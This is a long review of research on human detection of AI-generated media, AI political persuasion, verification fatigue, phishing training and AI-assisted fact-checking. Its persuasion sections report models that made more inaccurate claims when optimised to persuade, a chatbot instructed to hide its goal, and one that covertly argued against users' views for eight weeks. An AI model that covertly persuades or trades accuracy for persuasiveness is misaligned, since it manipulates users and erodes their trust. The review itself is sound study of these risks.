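People do much better with some AI-generated faces than with others. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1 percent. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2 percent on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Two-thirds of the portrait study's image pool was AI-generated, so the score is hard to compare with tests that use equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, though it is still well above guessing. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people using phones and 0.2 among those using computers.

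*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators. Before any training, people looking at single images scored about 57 percent when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, 75 to 82 percent when they came from GPT-5, and almost 90 percent when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator from 2024. StyleGAN2 leaves small flaws around hair, ears and earrings that untrained people miss, while the newer generators often make faces look too polished, which people notice at once. However, the study did not retouch the images, and a fraudster can choose whichever generator works best.

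Results for video are closer to those for voices. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They were right 62.5 percent of the time, with an average sensitivity of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "fake". In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found 60 percent accuracy among 87 people, who often mistook nature scenes for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested reviewers on crisis footage, and they correctly identified 60.3 percent of generated videos and 71.9 percent of real ones. They called real footage fake 22.8 percent of the time, a serious error if the footage is a warning of a flood or fire.

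### Readers who can tell

Most people cannot recognise AI-written text, though some readers are very good at it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, were written by AI. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave 60 articles to five people. Four of them rarely or never used AI for writing, and they labeled 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones AI-generated. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all did about as well. On average, the five experts caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled 4 percent of the human ones.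 They had no special training and received no feedback.

A majority vote of the five experts misjudged only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to avoid detection. The experts looked for overused words, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Individual experts were less reliable. One caught at least 87 percent of the fakes from earlier models but only 17 percent of those from OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the model had been told to write more like a human. All the models in the test are now old, so it is unclear how well the experts would do with current ones.

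Experts also face the base-rate problem. If 1 article in 100 were AI-generated, only about 19 percent of the articles an average expert flagged would be AI-generated. The majority vote of five readers wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but at $2 per reader, it costs $10 per article. A publisher might pay that for an important submission, but nobody would pay it for every message they receive.

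Good judges are also hard to identify without testing them. Russell's non-experts rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.4. Xue's participants predicted their own average score accurately, but overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who used AI more, or thought they knew more about it, tended to be more overconfident. Kim and Kim found that confident people and frequent AI users were better at spotting fake portraits. Experience can therefore help, but it can also raise confidence more than skill.

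### Practice and training

Players improved quickly with practice, then levelled off. In the 2021 listening game, people who played at least 20 rounds improved from 67 percent accuracy in the first ten to 80 percent, then stayed there. In the 2026 game, accuracy was 67 percent over the first five rounds and 71 percent among people who had played more than 15, with little change after about 20. Some of that gain may reflect who kept playing, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50. Players also learned the right answer after every clip, which rarely happens with a suspicious phone call.

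Just showing people examples seems to help less. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin where listeners spotted about 73 percent of fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly. Across the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, feedback, AI support and exaggerating the flaws in fakes raised accuracy to 65 percent on average. Because that figure includes AI support, it does not show how well people can learn to spot fakes alone.

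Guo and colleagues tested two kinds of training on 524 people. General training was a five-minute video and ten practice questions about flaws in images from all five generators. Specific training was shorter and covered only the generator whose images the person would see. The table shows accuracy on single images before and after training.

| Source of the fakes | General training | Specific training |
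|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

General training made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion set because they rejected more real photographs. They also rejected more in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups. Specific training had no such clear drawback. When 342 of the participants retook the test five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group.

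These results are encouraging for teaching visual inspection, but they probably overstate how useful it is in daily life. Every group was trained before the second test, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the task. More importantly, someone looking at a stranger's profile picture does not know which generator to suspect, so the realistic option is general training, which is the kind that led people to reject genuine photographs.

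### What the tests leave out

People in these experiments know that some of the items are fake. In one small study that Ramos reviews, people who had been told their partner in a typed conversation might be an AI judged correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who had not been told. Most victims of a cloned voice get no such warning. They may also be frightened, and poor phone audio can hide flaws in the voice.

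Knowing how a friend or relative speaks might help people spot a fake, but it also gives them a reason to trust the caller. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, recount the case of a bank manager in Hong Kong who recognised the voice of a company director he had spoken to before. The caller asked for transfers of $35 million, and the manager sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. In an experiment that Gohsen and colleagues review, people who knew a professor identified a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time, though they could also answer "no idea". Neither example shows how well parents would recognise a clone of their own child's voice.

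Other features of real life favour the listener. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and a listener on a real call can keep the caller talking. The listener can also ask about something only the real person would know, or consider whether the request makes sense. Most importantly, the listener can check the caller's identity through a separate channel, which works equally well however good the clone is.

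It is therefore probably harder to recognise a fake by ear in real life than in experiments, but easier to avoid being deceived by one if the person, unlike Del Mastro, thinks to check during the call and feels able to.

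## Experiments on AI persuasion and the number of claims to check

The burden on listeners depends on how many claims a persuasive AI makes and how much those claims change people's views, because calling a speaker back cannot settle whether an argument is sound.

The largest study of both AI persuasion and the number of claims to check is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. In its three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, an AI model tried to persuade participants of a political position in a text conversation. The experiments used 19 models and 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between the average final rating of people the AI tried to persuade and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

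The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Giving the model personal details about the listener added only 0.4 points. Post-training, the further training after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. Changing the prompt, or the instructions given to the model, raised it by up to 27 percent. Prompting the model to argue with facts and evidence worked best, and was more effective than prompting it to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

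The researchers then used AI to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and rate the accuracy of each using web search. On a sample, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
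|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

With the information prompt, 62 percent of the March 2025 model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI shifted people's views by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them, about seven per conversation, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, and 16 percent of them, about one per conversation, were inaccurate.

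The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models that try to include more information may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

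*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
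|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | Three hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead; £140 an hour; same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

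Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

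In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

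AI also persuaded people more than political advertising did in two experiments with 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). The experiments tested seven models from four companies. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. For an argument against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but a technical fault had blanked out the video, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so the comparison reflects how campaigns would use the two formats more than the quality of the arguments.

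### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people mainly because it makes more claims per conversation. Their AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

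This is strong evidence of a link, but slowing the AI also shortened its messages and gave listeners time to think of objections. The number of claims also can't fully explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. Yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

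Chen and colleagues found that the information prompt made some models more persuasive and others less. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were not associated with larger shifts, while those that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were. These results are correlations because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. Claim density is therefore a better guide to how much checking a conversation needs than to why it persuades.

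### Two hours of checking for 14 minutes of talk

If a listener needs three minutes to find a source for a claim and read the relevant passage, checking 37 claims would take 111 minutes. The conversations themselves typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the total under other assumptions.

| Persuader | Claims per conversation | At 1 minute each | At 3 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
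| Coached debater | about 4.6 | 5 min | 14 min | 46 min |
| Average AI conversation, 2025 experiments | 5.6 | 6 min | 17 min | 56 min |
| AI held to human speed and length, 2026 | 12 | 12 min | 36 min | 2 h |
| AI at full speed, 2026 | 37 | 37 min | 1 h 51 min | 6 h 10 min |

The last row describes models instructed to argue using information, so it is close to a worst case. Still, most people would believe or ignore what they had heard about one policy rather than spend two hours checking it.

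In the 2026 experiments, listeners could not tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Spot checks take less time than checking every claim. If 30 percent of claims are false, as in the most persuasive conditions of 2025, a listener who spends 15 minutes checking five at random has an 83 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. That may be enough to stop trusting the speaker. Spot checks would not identify the false claims outside the sample, or catch a speaker who misled with carefully chosen true ones.

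### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

A listener who knows that a chatbot is trying to change their mind can discount what it tells them without checking any of it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this on 1,500 UK adults, using 60 issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. All participants talked to the same chatbot but saw different notices.

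| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. The fuller notice said the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. People who saw this notice argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

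Reading such a notice takes seconds, much less time than checking claims. But people who discount a whole conversation may reject true claims along with false ones, and the effect might wear off if they saw the notice every day. The notice also depends on an honest sender, since a fraudster would ignore a disclosure law that a campaign might obey. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI, which is the kind of notice that had no effect here.

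### Is it reasonable to be persuaded by facts?

The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford thinks the 2025 results are good news. In *Language models are persuasive*, he points out that the models changed minds by offering evidence and arguments, which worked better than the psychological tricks researchers had tried. He compares the models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years. He expects people to learn to distrust models that sacrifice accuracy.

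The experiments support part of this. People responded more to information than to flattery of their values or identity, and telling a model to lie did not make it more persuasive. The same openness to evidence lets AI talk some people out of conspiracy theories. But listeners in the 2026 experiments were about as likely to be persuaded by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones, and felt they had learned just as much from them. They were responding to what looked like evidence, which can be a reasonable habit if most speakers are honest but gives little protection against a dishonest one.

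Stafford's prediction about trust depends on people finding out that they were misled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently correct AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the correct AI 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. Participants discussed only five questions, and people may learn more over months of use. But people seldom get such clear feedback on political claims, so the learning Stafford expects could be slow.

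### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all these studies paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen, so they measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun, but not how often one would begin outside a study. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns without losing their pay, and they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that the conversations held their interest, although they had already agreed to take part.

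Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tried to measure the effect of ordinary exposure to AI persuasion. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. That group's attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

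The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. These mentions were usually brief asides. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. The group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

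For most people, then, everyday chatbot use probably creates much less checking than the 111-minute figure suggests. The experiment is also limited because participants were paid to use the chatbot and knew they were in a study, and the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. A company could train a model to persuade more forcefully, though users would be more likely to notice. Political campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, and they can bring up politics first.

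## Surveys and experiments on fatigue and distrust

Most people may rarely meet a chatbot that is trying to change their politics, but they have to judge emails, phone calls, news stories and chatbot answers, and they may tire of it. Verification fatigue is a decline in willingness or ability to check, caused by having to check too often. People also use the term for feeling tired of checking and for distrusting everything. These don't always occur together. Someone can be tired of checking and still do it, and someone who believes nothing has no reason to check.

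The best evidence is on distrust and comes from randomised experiments that record how people rate both true and false information. The most striking figure on fatigue comes from a commercial survey. A few studies have tested the same people repeatedly, but most of these were designed to measure something else.

### Where people say they check

In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people what they would usually do if they decided to check something important in online news that they suspected was false. Its *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that more than half worried about telling real news from fake, as did more than 40 percent even in countries with widely trusted media, such as Denmark and Germany. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025) describes the importance of news sources that people already trust as the main finding. More than a third would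 turn to such a source, according to Goforth's *8 Takeaways from Oxford’s 2025 Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism*, while younger people were more likely than others to look on social media, including at other users' comments. This supports Simon and Altay's view that people do much of their checking when they decide whom to trust.

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the 27 markets where it asked about clicking through to original sources, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often did so from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. Only about 10 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent said they always or often click through, Press Gazette reports. The 4 percent figure therefore doesn't show that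 almost nobody clicks through, as The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* suggests.

Of the chatbot users who click through, 44 percent do so to verify facts and 43 percent to check the source. Both reasons are less common among people who click through from search engines or social media. If frequent clickers have the same reasons as other clickers, about 18 percent of people who use chatbots for news often click through to verify a fact. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable, and this is especially common in places with low press freedom or low trust in news, such as Turkey and Hungary.

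*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a much higher figure. The title refers to the extra work people do when an AI system suits their language or circumstances badly. In a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 84.6 percent said they cross-check AI output against another source. Most used Google. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5 percent said they check, compared with 80.8 percent of those who did not complain. The sample came from social media advertisements and professional networks. Nearly all respondents were under 35 and about four in five used AI every day, so the figure may not apply to other AI users, even in those two countries.

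### Why people report more checking than they do

Part of the difference between 18 and 84.6 percent comes from the questions. Oyemike and colleagues counted as a checker anyone who named an outside source, whether that person checked every answer or one a month. The typical checker named a single source. A person could truthfully say both that they cross-check AI output and that they often accept it without checking.

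Survey answers are also unreliable. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the 2026 report, points out in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer they think sounds good. The 2025 question also covered only what people do once they have decided to check. In daily life, they first have to notice that something is doubtful, then stop what they are doing.

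Records of behaviour avoid these problems but miss some checks. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied a university that sent its staff simulated phishing emails. Staff clicked on the link in 12.5 percent of these emails and reported 5.6 percent as suspicious. The low reporting rate does not show that few staff checked, because someone who inspects an email and deletes it leaves no record of the check. Logs of requests to AI checkers also miss every check that people make elsewhere.

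Self-reports can still help show who checks more. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire about how people verify and think about AI output. People who scored higher used more ways of checking and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. Surveys may therefore be better for ranking people than for measuring how often each person checks.

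### The survey of tiredness

The public relations agency PANBlast (2026) announced in March that two-thirds of Americans suffer from "AI credibility fatigue", which it defined as exhaustion from verifying sources. The figure, 66 percent of 1,000 adults, combines people who feel this "often" with those who feel it "sometimes", which most people could say of most chores. PANBlast coined the term and surveyed people only once. It also sells help with credibility to software and AI companies, so it benefits from a finding that buyers rely on familiar brands.

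The PANBlast survey is reasonable evidence that many Americans find checking tiresome, but it cannot show whether the feeling is growing or whether AI causes it. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not show that tired people check less. Fatigue was highest among Generation Z, the youngest group, at 80 percent, but the oldest group was the most likely to say they don't usually check credibility at all. Young people may feel more tired because they check more.

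### Warnings that lower belief in the truth

Experiments on distrust provide much stronger evidence because researchers can compare people who see a warning with similar people who do not. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) did this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, each in either a common form or one that the researchers hoped would do less harm.

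The table gives the US results, in points on the researchers' rating scale. A dash means the change could easily be due to chance.

| Posts | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that focus on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-checks that focus on the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | +0.10 |
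| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| The same coverage, with the context that misinformation is limited | −0.27 | +0.13 |

Fact-checks were the only posts that clearly improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. In Poland, no type of post clearly improved this ability, and ordinary coverage of misinformation reduced it. None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

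Whether such a post does more good than harm depends on how many true claims people see for every false one. If a point of doubt about a true claim is as harmful as a point of belief in a false one, the fact-checks that focus on who made the claim would do more harm than good once that number exceeded about three. For ordinary news coverage of misinformation, the threshold is barely more than one. But when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Lasting distrust would require people to see such messages repeatedly, which the experiment did not test.

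*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning specifically about AI. Some of the 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others watched a similar video about making art, or no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

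The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by a factor of 1.16. If people would otherwise call half the items fake, the video would raise that share to about 54 percent. Viewers rejected more genuine news and more false news, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Their sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who saw no video. Many said the video scared them and they no longer knew what to believe.

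This result is less certain than it looks because the main analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. When Tulin and colleagues compared how strongly each person leaned towards answering "fake", the groups did not differ clearly. A small effect is still plausible, given the larger study by Hoes and colleagues and Müller and Choong's finding that trust in real speech fell.

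The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight social media posts about science and health. GPT-4 wrote all of the posts, some accurate and others based on common rumours. A notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI" made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, so a label can make a simple factual claim seem more authoritative, while readers discount a careful explanation if no human expert wrote it. With so few posts, the result may depend on how those particular ones were written, but in general readers can't tell whether a post is true from a label about who wrote it.

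Asking people to look closely at the evidence may work better than warning them. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, had 212 people rate how realistic and surprising news images were, and how strongly each image supported its headline. They then rated their belief in false headlines at 4.14 out of 10, compared with 4.41 among 150 people who had not rated the images first. Belief in true headlines was about 4.8 in both groups. The improvement is small, and the two groups were in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. Every false headline came with an AI-generated image and every true one with a real photograph. Studying the image would probably help less against a false headline with a real photograph.

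### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Distrust helps people with something to hide dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 US adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants learned about a real political scandal and then about a hypothetical response from the politician. Some responses called the story misinformation and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

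Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The exception for video may not last, because the experiments predate today's better video generators. If viewers know that anyone can fake a convincing video, a politician's denial becomes more plausible. The politician can call a recording fake in one sentence, and a journalist may then have to find the original file, other witnesses or a second recording to show that it is real.

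### Is the alarm worse than the threat?

Simon and Altay had already called fears about AI and misinformation overblown in a 2023 paper with Hugo Mercier. Altay, Mercier and Alberto Acerbi have also found that most people encounter much less misinformation than public debate suggests. If so, frequent warnings could do more damage than the misinformation itself. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2025 review that adds to this case because it found that people are already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

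Suppose that 5 of every 100 news items a person sees are false, and that a warning raises the share they reject by 4 percentage points for both true and false items, about as much as in the Canadian experiment. They then reject 3.8 more true items and 0.2 more false ones, or 19 additional true items for each additional false one. Hoes and colleagues similarly conclude that wide-reaching fact-checks and constant media attention to misinformation may do more harm than good.

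Tulin and colleagues reply that the amount of false information varies by platform and topic, and that more scepticism may be sensible in a crisis. They also cite evidence that AI has already increased the scale of some propaganda operations. Doubt can lead people to read a fact-check, which may then persuade them that a true story is true. One false item can also matter far more than one true item. A reader who wrongly doubts an ordinary news story usually loses little, but a person who believes a fake kidnapper or investment adviser can lose their savings.

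The case against alarm is therefore persuasive for general warnings about news, because most news is true. It is much weaker for advice about unexpected requests for money. Such advice also doesn't have to make people distrust what they see and hear, since someone who always calls back before sending money can remain quite trusting in other respects.

### Asking staff to stay vigilant

Workplaces have given staff specific advice about fake messages for years, and many test whether staff follow it by sending them harmless imitations of phishing emails. Anyone who clicks on the link sees a short lesson. The best trial of this method, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight monthly tests in 2023. It compared four kinds of lesson with a control group, whose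 members saw only an error page when they clicked.

On average, the lessons lowered the share of employees who clicked by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered much more. For a fake warning about a login, about 3.4 percent of people clicked in the control group and 1.1 percent in the groups with lessons. For a fake notice about vacation policy, the rates were 31.0 and 30.8 percent. Over the eight months, 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once. Employees also had to take a longer security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click.

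People left more than half of the lessons within ten seconds and completed only 24 percent. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on later emails than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but finishing a page of plain text brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson taught them something.

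Other company studies are hardly more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary lessons did not help and may have made staff more likely to click. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) concludes that such programmes work mainly by reminding people of the threat, because staff rarely read the lessons. Ho and colleagues report that people in the 2024 study who received lessons did no better than those who received only emails warning of consequences for failing another test.

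These are good tests of whether a lesson reduces false accepts, because they measure what busy people do at work without knowing which email is the test. They don't measure false rejects, so the click rates would not show whether the lessons also led staff to ignore genuine emails from the payroll department. Every group in the San Diego trial received the same number of tests, so the trial cannot show the effect of asking hospital staff to be vigilant more or less often.

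### Do people check less as they go on?

Ho and colleagues looked at whether people grew tired of the lessons, in which case they should have completed fewer of them as the months went by. People completed 23 percent of the 9,049 lessons they saw for the first time and 24 percent of the 6,283 repeats. This is useful evidence, but only people who had clicked at least twice saw a repeat, and completion rates don't measure whether people check their emails.

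In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge whether news items were real or fake, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants spotted 71.2 percent of fake news among the first ten items, but only 60.9 percent among items 21 to 30. Their ability to recognise AI-written text stayed at about 56 percent throughout. The researchers suggest that judging whether a story is true takes more mental effort than judging who wrote it, and that somebody could exploit this by flooding people with content.

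Fatigue may not explain the large drop. Participants judged fewer than five items each on average, so most stopped long before item 21. The later figure therefore describes the few who continued, and they may have been worse at the task from the start. Loth and colleagues did not correct for this and call the result exploratory. The steady score for AI-written text is also weak evidence that this ability resists fatigue, because 56 percent is close to guessing and had little room to fall. Müller and Choong's players did not get worse over time, but they chose to keep playing and got feedback.

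Hydari and colleagues studied the longest record, which covers 19,341 university staff and 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. The click rate was 20 percent among staff who had clicked on the previous email and 9.3 percent among those who had not. Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. Once the researchers allowed for that, clicking on an email and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next one by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

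Fatigue is one possible reason, but Hydari and colleagues think some people become bolder when they fail a test and nothing bad happens. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar persuasive tactics, which points to habit more than to general tiredness. It largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or told staff clearly how to report a suspicious email. The study compared people who failed a test with people who passed it, whereas fatigue would show up in a comparison between people who had faced many tests and people who had faced few.

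The evidence for verification fatigue is weak. Many people say they are tired of checking, but no study here shows that frequent checking makes the same person check less often or less accurately. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive many or few messages to check, mix genuine messages with fakes, and follow everyone for several months. It would record both how often people checked and how often they were right.

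The San Diego results suggest a simpler explanation than fatigue for many skipped checks. Staff left more than three-quarters of the lessons unfinished the first time they saw one, before they could have grown tired of them. Ho and colleagues think people at work treat security as secondary to their immediate task, much as Herley argued about computer users in 2009. If so, making each check quicker might make people more careful, while asking them to check less often would not help much.

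## Experiments on people checking with AI help

An AI checker can speed up checking by finding evidence or giving a verdict. Its value depends on how much it improves people's judgment of the item they are checking, and on how well they judge when the AI is wrong or no longer available.

### Four weeks of help at MIT

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person saw four news headlines with images, two real and two fabricated, and judged whether each was real. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. The AI searched the web for the headline, looked for flaws in the image, and tried to change the minds of people who had answered wrongly. Participants then rated the same items again, and finally judged four new ones without the AI.

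The AI's help raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99 percent. But when they later judged new items alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they mistook more fabricated items for real ones.

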